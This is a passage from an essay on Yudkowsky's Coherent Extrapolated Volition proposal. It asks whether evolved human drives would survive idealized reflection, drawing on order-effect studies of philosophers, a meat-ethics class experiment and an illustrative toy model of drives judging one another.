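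Fred's case looks simpler on this account. He already believes that hatred is no reason to kill, so he might give up his plan as soon as he saw that hatred was behind it, without the AI first having to imagine him with less hatred. But if he saw this and still wanted to kill Steve, self-knowledge would not be enough. He could use greater self-control to get rid of either his hatred or the conscience that stops him from acting on it. Arbital's account raises the question of which parts of the self should control which other parts, but gives no general answer.

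One of its pizza examples is a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. You could still help her, perhaps by letting her choose from all three at once, or by working out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. Another is a vegetarian who would like the taste of pepperoni best, but whom you wouldn't help by giving it to him. Most people would agree that his principle should overrule his appetite, but the example doesn't explain why. If a man were starving himself because of a principle he learned from a cult, most people would say his appetite should overrule the principle.

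CEV also has a smaller role in Yudkowsky's plans than it did in 2004. Arbital's account calls it too difficult a goal for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligent AI, partly because even phrases like "know more" are complicated and depend on values. If such AI is twenty years away or less, the account recommends starting with a more limited system that carries out a relatively simple task and ends the immediate danger. People might then agree to attempt CEV with their second AI.

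In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky is more doubtful still. Arbital's account had suggested weighing people's wishes through bargaining, in which a minority could use its influence on what it cared about most. He credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a flaw in one version of this, in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if people don't reach an agreement. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. The 1 per cent chance that one of them becomes dictator is enough to cancel out everyone else's chance of heaven, so they can demand the entire future in exchange for not harming anyone. Yudkowsky writes that anyone who can't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

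In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares still call CEV "our own stab" at deciding whose values a superintelligence should serve. They would extrapolate the volition of all living humans, because this is the most obvious arrangement for people who disagree to settle on. Animals and other beings would count through the humans who care about them, or who would care if they knew more. The AI would have to solve only enough of the problems in human life to avoid a catastrophically bad result. But they accept that CEV may be the wrong approach, and they consider the subject a distraction while nobody can give an AI any particular goal.

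Yudkowsky was no more hopeful about the technical problem in August 2026, when he debated the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky saying that superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving indicated strong disagreement.

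## Which view coherent extrapolated volition assumes

Yudkowsky published his paper on CEV in 2004, three years before *Thou Art Godshatter*, so the proposal can't rest on that essay, although it could rest on the same ideas. Readers can find support in the paper for both the godshatter view and the override view, partly because it contains three kinds of statement: premises that must be true for CEV to make sense, predictions about what extrapolated people would want, and a few hopes. There may be no reason to build CEV if a premise is false, whereas a false prediction means that CEV would produce a different future from the one Yudkowsky expected.

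### Hundreds of drives

The clearest evidence for the godshatter view comes from Yudkowsky's attack on people who would give a superintelligence a short list of moral principles, which he calls Ten Commandments. He imagines writing everything a person wants as a sum:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is a possible outcome, and each term is how strongly one drive favours it. The number 245 is only illustrative, but Yudkowsky does claim that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Suppose programmers copy the first ten into an AI as rough versions V₁ to V₁₀. The AI will make some mistakes because V₁ is not quite the same as U₁, and much worse ones because it lacks U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ entirely. For example, if safety is among the ten and liberty is not, the AI will lock everyone indoors to prevent a few accidents.

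He thinks real proposals would do even worse, because their supporters want to copy ten moral statements without any of the emotions behind them. "Protect human life" sounds sensible to someone who also loves freedom and fun, and so knows roughly where protection should stop.

The sum is a simplification, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, since people don't run on utility functions. It supports the claim that human values consist of a great many drives, but it would work equally well if the drives came from culture or a designer. It also doesn't imply that every drive is worth keeping, since a faithful copy of all 245 would presumably include envy and the hatred of outsiders. The argument gives programmers a reason to avoid losing drives by accident, but it doesn't settle whether people should choose to give some up.

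### Where an AI can find a standard

When asked why an AI should pay attention to extrapolated volitions at all, Yudkowsky answered that any opinion a person has about what people should care about comes from a human brain. For example, if a woman believes that fairness matters most, her belief is already part of what the AI would extrapolate.

He gives a similar answer to those who think that most other people are rotten and would still be rotten after extrapolation. Anyone who makes this complaint, he argues, is comparing people with something nicer, which a human mind also imagined. CEV is supposed to work through the part of a person that rejects horrible outcomes.

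Yudkowsky objects that a programmer who extrapolates people's compassion but leaves out their hatred, to improve the result, has already judged one emotion to be better than the other. He would rather have the AI use everyone's ability to make such judgements than one programmer's conclusions. The same applies to rights, since an AI can only learn of a right from people who believe in it, even if they believe it holds whatever anyone thinks.

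One reader, Samantha Atkins, suggested that the most desirable volition might belong to a rare individual. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can only tell which volition is most desirable by starting from people's own judgements. The extrapolation has to climb from "the foothills of your current self", because the volition it is meant to reach can't guide it.

This is close to the godshatter view's claim that nobody can judge human drives from a standpoint independent of them. But CEV needs only a weaker premise about where an AI should look. Someone who believes in moral facts can agree that an AI would have to discover them through human judgement, much as astronomers discover planets through telescopes. Stanovich could also agree, since he denies that reflection starts from a neutral standpoint. The premise rules out only an override that starts from no human attitudes.

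### Human and humane

The best evidence that CEV assumes the override view is Yudkowsky's distinction between "human", meaning what people are, and "humane", meaning "that which, being human, we wish we were". He says that an extrapolated volition has to capture both. CEV therefore allows for disowning drives, which is one of the four meanings of override.

"Humane" covers more than kindness. A person might wish to be braver or funnier, and Yudkowsky's list of what he values in humanity includes naughtiness and juvenile mischief along with compassion and serene wisdom. A person can also become more humane without losing a drive completely. A man could, for example, keep some of his anger but stop letting it determine what he does. When Yudkowsky explains why people's wishes might come to agree, he mentions "impulses that would play lesser relative roles" in the people they wished they were.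 In terms of the sum, a lesser role is a smaller weight on a term.

Yudkowsky also thinks that hatred tends to lose influence when an AI combines many people's wishes. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. Hatred could lose influence in this way even if none of the haters wished to stop hating.

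Yudkowsky hopes that CEV would favour people's better impulses. He writes that extrapolating volition "seeks out the light in human nature", then adds, "I think. I'm not sure about this part." He also expects most people to have some wish to be better, but he bases this on intuition and calls that reasoning worthless.

Yudkowsky worries that perhaps only 20 per cent of people are nice or would become so. The other 80 per cent wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds, since they would lose nothing by it. He calls this outcome a real possibility, but refuses to design CEV to prevent it. He thinks programmers who adjust the procedure until it gives the answer they wanted might as well abandon it.

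If CEV did fail in this way, Yudkowsky would consider extrapolating an idealized human with "an initial push toward altruism". The programmers would then be choosing in advance which human drives should prevail. CEV itself lets people decide which drives to disown, and he can only hope that they would disown the cruel ones.

### From normative altruism to godshatter

Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had specified much more of the result. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treats several evolved tendencies as errors for an AI to correct. He imagines four equally able people who want to lead a tribe. One admits that he wants the perks, and another modestly promises to do as well as anyone else. A third wants the perks but lies about her abilities, and the others can tell. The fourth sincerely believes that he would do far better than the others, and he wins the most support even though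 he is wrong. Selection therefore favours people who sincerely overestimate themselves and believe they seek power for the good of the tribe.

This led Yudkowsky to a surprisingly hopeful conclusion. If people can always rationalize what they do, their moral principles have little effect on their behaviour, so selection can give them very generous principles while hardly reducing their fitness. Without the rationalizing, the same principles would make them altruists nearly all the time. He wanted the AI to learn the reasoning behind its programmers' moral opinions and discount whatever came from rationalization or factual mistakes.

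He also wanted to base the AI on the psychology that nearly all humans share, rather than on its programmers' beliefs. Selfishness is part of that shared psychology, but each person's selfishness favours somebody different. He argued that if you superimpose everyone on Earth, the selfish drives mostly cancel and the altruistic ones reinforce each other. He called the intended result "normative altruism".

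CEV keeps the idea of cancellation and the comparison with a laser, but drops the requirement that the result be altruism. Three years later, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky approves of a much more mixed collection of desires, including the love of chocolate and the search for status. Before 2001, he had spent a year or two relying entirely on the possibility that an objective morality existed outside humanity. He then moved to altruism, later to whatever people would want on reflection, and finally to praise for the many desires they already have.

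His apparently steady movement towards the godshatter view may reflect a change of topic more than a change in his views. The 2007 essay compares humans with creatures who care only about fitness, and doesn't discuss whether altruism should prevail over people's other desires.

### Is every override internal?

One argument would reconcile the two views within CEV:

1. CEV drops a drive only if the extrapolated person judges that it should not count.
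2. That judgement comes from the person's own psychology.
3. That psychology consists of evolved fragments shaped by culture.
4. So every override in CEV is one part of human nature overruling another.

The first step is false as it stands. Hatred can lose its influence because other people's hatred opposes it, without anyone judging it to be bad. A drive can also fade during the extrapolation. A man who loves puns might become so clever in the AI's model of him that he sees every pun coming and stops laughing, without having decided to give up puns.

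CEV has some protection against this, because a person's volition is supposed to include only the changes they would want included. If the man wouldn't want to lose his sense of humour by becoming cleverer, the AI should allow for that. The first step therefore works better as a statement of the design's aim, that no drive should drop out of a person's volition against their wishes about the extrapolation.

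The programmers also have some influence, because they write the first definition of volition. By including the phrase about the people we wished we were, they give special weight to the wish to be rid of a drive. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Whether someone's drive is overridden could depend partly on this choice, made by a few people they never met.

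The second step is more secure, although facts about the world also matter. A man might stop enjoying fishing when he learns how much fish suffer. That fact comes from outside his nature, but it changes what he enjoys only because he already has some sympathy for animals.

The third step holds if "shaped by culture" is read broadly. People construct principles by learning and arguing, and someone may live by a principle that matches no evolved drive, as Gandhi did. On that reading, whatever overrules a drive in CEV has grown out of human nature, though sometimes very indirectly.

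That seems right, but it gives the godshatter view little support. If people who rebel against their nature still act in accordance with it, as Yudkowsky holds in the essay that *[SEQ RERUN] Rebelling Within Nature* summarizes, then a hermit who has trained himself to want nothing follows human nature as much as a man enjoying an ice cream. An override can come entirely from within human nature and still remove most of a person's original desires. Unlike CEV, the godshatter view recommends keeping those desires.

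CEV also seems to give one part of the mind more authority than Yudkowsky later thought it had. In 2008 he told a reader that the whole mind judges each of its parts, with no fixed order. He describes himself similarly in the CEV paper, as "compelled to judge my compulsions". Yet an AI following CEV would start with Fred's desires about his desires, which is closer to Stanovich's view.

### If reason finds an independent truth

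De Lazari-Radek and Singer think reason can grasp moral truths that don't depend on human attitudes, so they would reject the conclusion that every override is internal. A person who stopped favouring her relatives after grasping such a truth would be using her own mind but responding to something outside it, as she does when following a geometric proof.

Yudkowsky doubts that there is any such truth, but he planned for the possibility. If some moral argument is so self-evident that every open-minded human who hears it must accept it, then extrapolated people would accept it too, and the AI would act accordingly. If human judgement depends on some power of carbon atoms that no computer can match, he expects the AI to find that it can't predict people's moral judgements, and the attempt to fail harmlessly.

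None of these cases needs special code, but the provision covers only truths that can persuade people. If an insect's suffering mattered as much as a child's, but no human could ever come to believe it, however well informed, CEV would never act on this truth. If one person in twenty could see it, the others might still outweigh them. Extrapolated humanity could also agree on an argument with a mistake too subtle for anyone to notice.

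A believer in independent moral truth may find this worrying, but would have trouble doing better. Programmers who wrote what they believed was the moral truth directly into the AI would be relying on whatever had persuaded them, after much less thought than CEV calls for. CEV therefore requires people to trust human reflection more than any moral conclusion programmers have reached so far, but it doesn't require moral truth to depend on human attitudes.

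### Does it matter that a drive evolved?

The definition of CEV doesn't refer to evolution. The AI would find out whether Fred wants to be free of his hatred, regardless of whether it came from his genes or his uncle. By contrast, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* makes evolutionary science part of the definition of human values. In CEV, a drive's history matters only if learning about it changes what people want. Extrapolated people would know more than people do now, presumably including a good deal of biology, and some of them might change their minds as a result, as Dale and Saad suggest.

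Sometimes the evolutionary history would expose a factual mistake. A man who is sure he would make the best chief might reconsider after learning why selection favours people who think so. He only needs to want the tribe to have a good chief, and doesn't need a theory about evolution and morality. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues that shouting about politics feels like making progress because human psychology evolved in tribes of a couple of hundred people.

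Deciding that a value is worthless merely because something mindless produced it is different. Yudkowsky discussed this idea in 2001 as the rule of derivative validity: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." He thought people rely on the rule instinctively and that it would help an AI protect itself. For example, if radiation changed one of the AI's goals, the AI would have no reason to respect the new goal, since radiation is not a source of moral insight.

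But every human value traces back to a time before life, when nothing could make a value valid. Applied without limit, the rule eliminates all values, including whatever reason people had for following it. Yudkowsky concluded that unless morality is objective, an invalid cause must at some point have had a valid effect. He said he was "slightly shaky" on the details.

This is a good reason not to reject everything that evolved, but it doesn't tell anyone where to stop applying the rule.

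In CEV, a drive's evolutionary origin therefore counts against it only if extrapolated people think it does, or if learning about that origin corrects some other belief on which the drive depends. Extrapolated people could also be wrong about this. In the CEV paper, Yudkowsky remarks that thinking about the physical causes of morality makes some people feel an existential emptiness "for no good reason". He evidently expects clearer thinking to remove that feeling. But CEV has no rule that would preserve love if clearer thinking made most people feel that love was pointless.

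### Four drives

The differences are easier to see with particular drives. *Thou Art Godshatter* mentions all four of the following, or something close to them.

| Drive | A reason to keep it | A reason to override it | What matters under CEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for sweet food | People enjoy it for its own sake | It harms health where sugar is cheap | Whether they want to lose the craving or only the harm |
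| Boredom | It keeps people from repeating one pleasure forever | It stops them from staying with the best pleasure they know | Whether they would still want novelty if they understood its effects |
| Preference for kin | Loving particular people is part of a good life | Everyone's good matters equally | Whether people accept one another's partiality |
| Pleasure in outranking others | Rivalry makes life more interesting | Somebody has to lose | Whether people want it to count, and at whose expense |

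Sweet food is the easiest case. Stanovich would have people resist the craving because eating sweets damages their health. Someone who holds the godshatter view can agree, but also hope for harmless chocolate. If an AI following CEV could provide it, most people would have no reason to resist the craving. A few might still wish they didn't care about sweets, perhaps because they think such pleasures are beneath them, and CEV would take that wish into account too.

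People disagree more deeply about boredom. Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would put first on a short list of human qualities, and claims that losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value. The boredom he means is selective. According to a summary that MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* reposted, people don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but they do want to get bored with one level of a video game, and changing the shade of its pixels shouldn't make it interesting again.

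A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against Against Boredom* takes the other side, suggesting that people might one day give up boredom to pursue pleasure directly. The commenter accepts that nobody should tamper with boredom before understanding why it exists, and would wait until people knew all the consequences and had little left to gain from further growth.

CEV would also have people learn the consequences first, but it matters which version of a person then makes the choice. A woman who could no longer get bored would probably be content with that, as with almost anything else. Her contentment proves nothing unless she would have welcomed the change while she could still get bored. If her reflection beforehand could plausibly end either way, Yudkowsky would have the AI keep both options open.

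Preference for kin shows how CEV can differ from both views. On the godshatter view, a father would go on caring most about his own daughter. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would ask him to justify this impartially. Under CEV, he would probably want his love for her to count, but every other father would want the same for his own child, and an AI can't put every child first. These wishes conflict, much as selfish drives do in Yudkowsky's 2001 argument. However, the fathers could all agree that parents should be free to give their own children special care. An AI that acted on this agreement would protect that freedom but would not itself favor any child.

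The pleasure of outranking others is the most troubling of the four. Much of it is harmless, and a chess player may be happy to love winning. Two players can't both be champion, so their wishes for an AI's help would cancel out. But these wishes cancel out only when people want to look down on different rivals. If most people enjoy looking down on the same small group, their wishes add up, as love does.

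The group's own objections might stop the AI from acting, since Yudkowsky wanted agreement to be easier to block than to create, although he was no longer sure that the first version of CEV should include this rule. But people who wanted inferiors could ask for new minds designed to be inferior, and those minds could not object, because they would have no volitions to count until they existed. A Last Judge might refuse to let the AI go ahead. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on how many people were ashamed of wanting inferiors.

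## Would evolved drives survive extrapolation?

CEV doesn't specify which drives to keep, so whether love, envy or the desire for revenge would survive depends on what extended reflection would do to the people who have them. Nobody can test that directly, but researchers have studied much shorter periods of reflection, from fifteen seconds to a single class. Their results give little support to the idea that trained and thoughtful people reliably overcome influences they would disown.

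### Philosophers and the order of questions

A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. People usually judge pushing to be worse. Whether or not they are right, their answer shouldn't depend on which case they read first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied the order of the cases. The order shifted the philosophers' judgements about as much as it shifted the comparison groups'. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a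 side effect. Sixty-two per cent of the philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first.

Perhaps they had answered too fast. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. This group took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the rest.

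Extra thought didn't reduce the effect of order. When Switch came first, 24 per cent of participants rated Switch and Push as morally equal, and when Push came first, 45 per cent did. The shift was about as large with the delay as without it, and about as large for philosophers as for non-philosophers. It was no smaller among philosophers who knew these cases well, claimed expertise on them or said they already had a stable opinion. Among 99 professors specializing in ethics, some of whom saw a trapdoor case in place of Push, the share who rated their two cases as equal was 26 per cent when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. That is a larger shift than other philosophers showed, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into it, because they made many such comparisons.

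They also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Of the philosophers whose first scenario described the results as deaths, 79 per cent chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first scenario described the same results as lives saved.

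Some of these answers may be more reasonable than they look. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than saving exactly 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, participants should have responded to the wording in the same way in the second scenario, but their second answers moved towards their first. They leave open that someone may find another rational explanation.

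With the delay, 39 per cent of participants rated the two boxcar cases as equal, compared with 54 per cent without it. Thinking for longer led people to draw more distinctions, but those distinctions depended on the order of the cases as much as before.

The evidence about principles is weaker than the evidence about cases. In the 2015 study, the order of the cases made no detectable difference to whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, so the most striking result of 2012 did not replicate. But their opinions on a different principle, about harming someone face to face, did depend on which cases they had read.

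The main finding seems solid. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed it. Order effects may not require strong emotion, since Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, report them without emotional engagement.

But some judgements barely change with order. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of Push was 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, while the rating of Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes that order affects only judgements of actions people normally find acceptable, and only when the case just before involved an action they found unacceptable. If that is right, a firm reaction pulls a weaker one towards it, so someone who considers Push first would still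 be revolted by pushing the hiker but would become less tolerant of using the switch.

### Students and meat

Those experiments measured opinions about hypothetical boxcars, but in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer studied what students ate. They randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Then they compared campus dining receipts from before and after, which they had for 495 of the students.

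Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat ethics and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. The groups differed more in their opinions than in their purchases, with 43 per cent of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the other group. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, also found a decline in later classes.

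This is some evidence that moral argument can lead people to act against an appetite that natural selection plausibly gave them. But the receipts don't show whether anyone stopped wanting meat. A student who orders a bean burrito while still wanting steak has overruled the drive, not lost it. The researchers also couldn't tell which part of the teaching made the difference, so the students may have responded to one another as much as to the arguments.

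### How far this is from extrapolation

An AI following CEV would try to predict what people would think after a year of study, or fifty years of growing up, with far better information. Fifteen seconds is a tiny fraction of that, and even the philosophers' long careers had not given them an accurate view of their own minds. Someone who could see that the first case had influenced their answer to the second might correct that answer, just as the man who wants to outlaw green shoes changes his mind when he sees how bitter he is. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise wouldn't be swayed much by order, though they haven't found any such people.

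Unlike an experimenter, the AI could also present the cases to a model of the same person in both orders and compare the answers. If they differed, it would have found what Yudkowsky calls spread, and should leave the question open to protect people from a false answer. But if most moral conclusions depended on the order in which people met the arguments, an AI following CEV might find very little it could act on.

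Laboratory results also can't show whether such influences fade or grow over a lifetime. Someone might meet every argument so many times, in every order, that the first encounter no longer mattered. Or an early judgement might lead them to adopt a principle, and then to choose friends and books that give them more reasons to hold it. According to *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples*, reflective reasoning often correlates with certain philosophical decisions, but it is often unclear whether it causes them.

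### A toy model of drives that judge one another

A toy model, invented here as an illustration, shows how small differences could grow. A person has three drives, for compassion, status and revenge, and their strengths are weights that add up to 1. In each round of reflection, he judges every drive from the standpoint of all three. When he feels compassionate, for example, he thinks well of compassion and badly of revenge.

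| Standpoint | Rating of compassion | Rating of status | Rating of revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Status | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Revenge | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

A drive's average rating gives more say to the stronger drives. Each drive's weight then changes as follows:

new weight = old weight × average rating ÷ total

The total is the sum of old weight times average rating over all three drives, so the new weights again add up to 1.

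Suppose the weights start at 0.4 for compassion, 0.3 for status and 0.3 for revenge. Compassion's average rating is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, which is 1.05. Status averages 1.06 and revenge 0.77. After one round the weights are about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.24. If the person goes on reflecting, compassion eventually ends up with all the weight.

Other starting points lead elsewhere, even though the ratings are the same:

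| Starting weights (compassion, status, revenge) | After one round | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.43, 0.33, 0.24 | Compassion alone |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.17, 0.32, 0.51 | Revenge alone |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.09, 0.84, 0.07 | Status alone |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 | Compassion alone |

The last row shows that the drive that starts strongest doesn't always end strongest. Revenge starts with the most weight, but its ratings from the other two drives are low. Status soon overtakes it and leads for several rounds, and then compassion overtakes status.

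The result also depends on when the reflection stops. In the first example, status grows from 0.30 to 0.36 over three rounds before it starts to shrink. An AI that looked only that far ahead would conclude that the person was becoming more ambitious.

New information can change the ratings. Suppose the vengeful person in the second row learns that people despise those who take revenge. From the standpoint of status, he now rates revenge at 0.2 instead of 0.8. He ends up caring only about status instead of only about revenge, and he still doesn't become compassionate.

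All these people end up with a single drive because they rate each drive highest from its own standpoint, so a drive that gets far enough ahead keeps gaining. If they instead rate each drive at 1 from its own standpoint and the others at 1.2, the weakest drive always has the highest average rating, and all three move towards an equal share. A person like this thinks that his ambition needs some compassion, and that his compassion would be dull without some ambition. If every rating is the same, the weights never change.

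Nobody knows which set of ratings is closest to real human psychology, and real people have far more than three drives. The model also leaves out other people. But it does show that knowing which drives evolved, or even how strong each one is now, isn't enough to tell which would survive. You would also need to know what people think of each drive when the other drives motivate them.

### Would reflection flatten people's values?

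Someone who holds the godshatter view has reason to dislike most of those endings, including the compassionate one, because a person who cared only about relieving suffering would no longer value music, jokes or rivalry.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, expect reflection to simplify people's values somewhat, and see this as an advantage. They regret that human values depend so much on evolutionary and cultural accidents, and wonder whether they would still want regular doses of ice cream if they could choose their own preferences. Simpler and more consistent values would also be easier to build into an AI.

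The same paper explains why simplicity is dangerous by describing an all-powerful genie that enforces whatever moral theory it is given, exactly as stated, forever. Told to maximize pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one blissful experience. Told to minimize suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that no moral theory devised so far would produce a universe people want.

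They could reply that these are simple theories imposed on people with complicated values, whereas reflection would simplify the values themselves. If a man gives up his love of ice cream after careful thought, nobody has taken anything from him. CEV is also meant to include only changes that people would want included, so a woman who values variety for its own sake could keep her many small pleasures even if she couldn't justify each one.

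That answers the worry only if reflection is fair to pleasures of this kind, and it may not be. Reflection consists largely of giving reasons, which are much easier to give for some values than for others. A woman who believes in equality can explain why at length, but a man who loves puns may have little to say in their defense. If drives are kept only when people can argue for them, his will tend to be dropped, however much he enjoys it. An extrapolation could reduce this bias by treating "I like it" as a sufficient reason when nobody is harmed.

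Muehlhauser and Helm's own suggestion for finding a person's values seems to increase the risk. Neuroscientists distinguish a brain system that chooses actions by predicting their results from an older one that repeats what worked before. Muehlhauser and Helm propose that the first, "model-based" system may contain something like a hidden and fairly consistent set of preferences, and that people would not endorse the "blind" and "stupid" judgements of the second if they understood them. This resembles Stanovich's distinction between the analytic and autonomous systems, and it has the same weakness, since Huck Finn's quick sympathy for Jim was wiser than his considered principles. The proposal is useful for finding where a person's choices conflict, but always siding with the model-based system needs further argument.

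### Would reflection make the worst drives secure?

People who favour reflective override have the opposite worry, that cruel drives might pass every test. Yudkowsky imagined such a case in his story *Three Worlds Collide*, about an alien species that eats its own children. As Carlsmith describes them, the aliens endorse the practice on reflection, and kept it when they became able to change it. Their word for "good" translates as "to eat children". The story is coherent and shows that a creature could reflect as long as it liked and still approve of something horrible, though it isn't evidence about humans. In the toy model, revenge can be the only drive left even if the calculation contains no mistake.

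Yudkowsky's worst case for humans is that 80 per cent of extrapolated people turn out to be unkind. Besides allowing the torture of newly created minds, this majority might rewrite the procedure to count only its own wishes. It might also arrange for the kinder 20 per cent to grow up selfish, which would make the unkindness permanent because nobody would remain to argue against it.

A reader named Christian Rovner said this made him uncomfortable, as he wanted people to have some protection that no majority could remove. Yudkowsky answered that programmers who wrote in such a guarantee would be taking over the world. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would probably write a bill of rights for itself, perhaps a permanent one. But he refused to put one in the first version, because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

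Yudkowsky defends this restraint by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a superintelligence and humble enough to fear that their own morality contains errors. You can't just tell them to adopt your values, because they would say the same to you. He thinks the best advice is to extrapolate the volition of everyone on Earth, and that he should therefore follow that advice himself.

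The argument is persuasive against programmers who would write their own opinions into an AI, but less so if you have good reason to believe in the unkind 80 per cent. In that case, telling al-Qaeda to consult everyone would still produce a cruel result, and you might prefer to advise both teams not to build anything. Yudkowsky allows for this possibility. He says programmers must not steer a running CEV but may switch it off or let a Last Judge do so.

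Yudkowsky suggests some replacements in case the programmers switch off the extrapolation. One is an imaginary civilization of people in the 99th percentile for kindness, which would require somebody to decide who counted as kind. Each replacement would give the programmers more influence over which drives survive, which he was trying to avoid.

Some historical evidence counts against the worst case. Yudkowsky points out that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over a few thousand years, and that the horror of segregated buses is still within living memory. People had much the same evolved drives throughout that period, so those drives are at least compatible with ending slavery. But people today judge the improvement by the values they ended up with, and the al-Qaeda programmers would judge progress differently. History also includes reflective people who argued themselves into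 cruelty. The improvement is a reason to be hopeful about extrapolation, but probably not to be confident about it.

### Which version of a person should the AI consult?

The same person might want different things after different kinds of reflection, though the objections so far assume a single result. Fred could spend fifty years studying economics or fifty years in a monastery, and either might count as growing up. If one Fred forgives Steve and the other still hates him, it is unclear which of them expresses Fred's volition.

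In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Carlsmith argues that a person has many possible idealized selves, that these selves may disagree, and that there may be no further fact that makes one of them the authority. The person may eventually have to choose which one to listen to. Asking an idealized self wouldn't settle the choice, because the person would first have to decide which one to ask.

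In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that a perfectly informed adviser couldn't judge some lives fairly, because the adviser would know all the alternatives. Someone raised in a closed religious community may find a contentment in it that a person who has lived in fifty other ways could never feel. An adviser used to near-perfect existence might also see an ordinary human life the way a brilliant person would see severe brain damage, and recommend ending it. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson discuss these objections in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), and suggest that CEV might avoid some of them by consulting many versions of a person, who would bargain like members of a parliament.

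A parliament would help with the first problem, because no single member would need to have lived every life. It also fits the godshatter view well, since drives that only some versions of a person kept would still be represented. But someone has to choose which versions become members. If the programmers chose mostly versions who had become monks, that choice would largely determine which drives survived.

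Muehlhauser and Helm list the choice of procedure among the unsolved problems of value extrapolation, and regard the condition that people "had grown up farther together" as especially vulnerable. That seems right, because people can grow up together in many ways. A thousand years of public debate might favour the drives that sound best in public, while the same time spent in village life might favour loyalty and gossip.

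Yudkowsky is willing to try a few definitions that differ only in how far the AI extrapolates and the order in which it applies the steps. He would accept any end point that gives people a good place to live. The AI could also survey the possible procedures and their end points to see whether one stood out as best.

This is reasonable when the end points differ over details, but they might differ completely over the fate of a single drive. If revenge survives in one end point and disappears in another, and each is good by its own standards, then "a good place to live" has to exclude one or allow both. Whoever decides will be using their present values. This should not surprise a godshatter defender or Stanovich, because both deny that anyone can judge from outside all human attitudes.

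### Would different people end up wanting the same things?

Even if each person had only one idealized self, those selves might disagree with one another. Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* applies Yudkowsky's warnings about AI to humans. Yudkowsky argued that a future without boredom, or one where people have wonderful experiences that aren't about anything real, would lose nearly all its value. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with such futures. If they still would be after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards a future shaped by their values would be almost as worthless as one shaped by a paperclip-maximizing AI.

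Goals that favor the same actions in ordinary life can lead to very different outcomes when someone pursues each of them to the limit. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the writer Scott Alexander. On the San Francisco Bay Area's railway, it makes no difference which line you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the lines run to opposite sides of the map. Similarly, under nearly every moral outlook, people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. A utilitarian who wants the most happiness might agree on every practical question with one who wants the least suffering, even though the first would ultimately fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it to prevent suffering.

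Evolved drives add a more familiar kind of disagreement, in which Bob wants good things for himself and his family while Sally wants them for herself and hers. Reflection might weaken these preferences, or people might start to care about everyone else once their own families have enough. Carlsmith calls the idea that values would converge in this way a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

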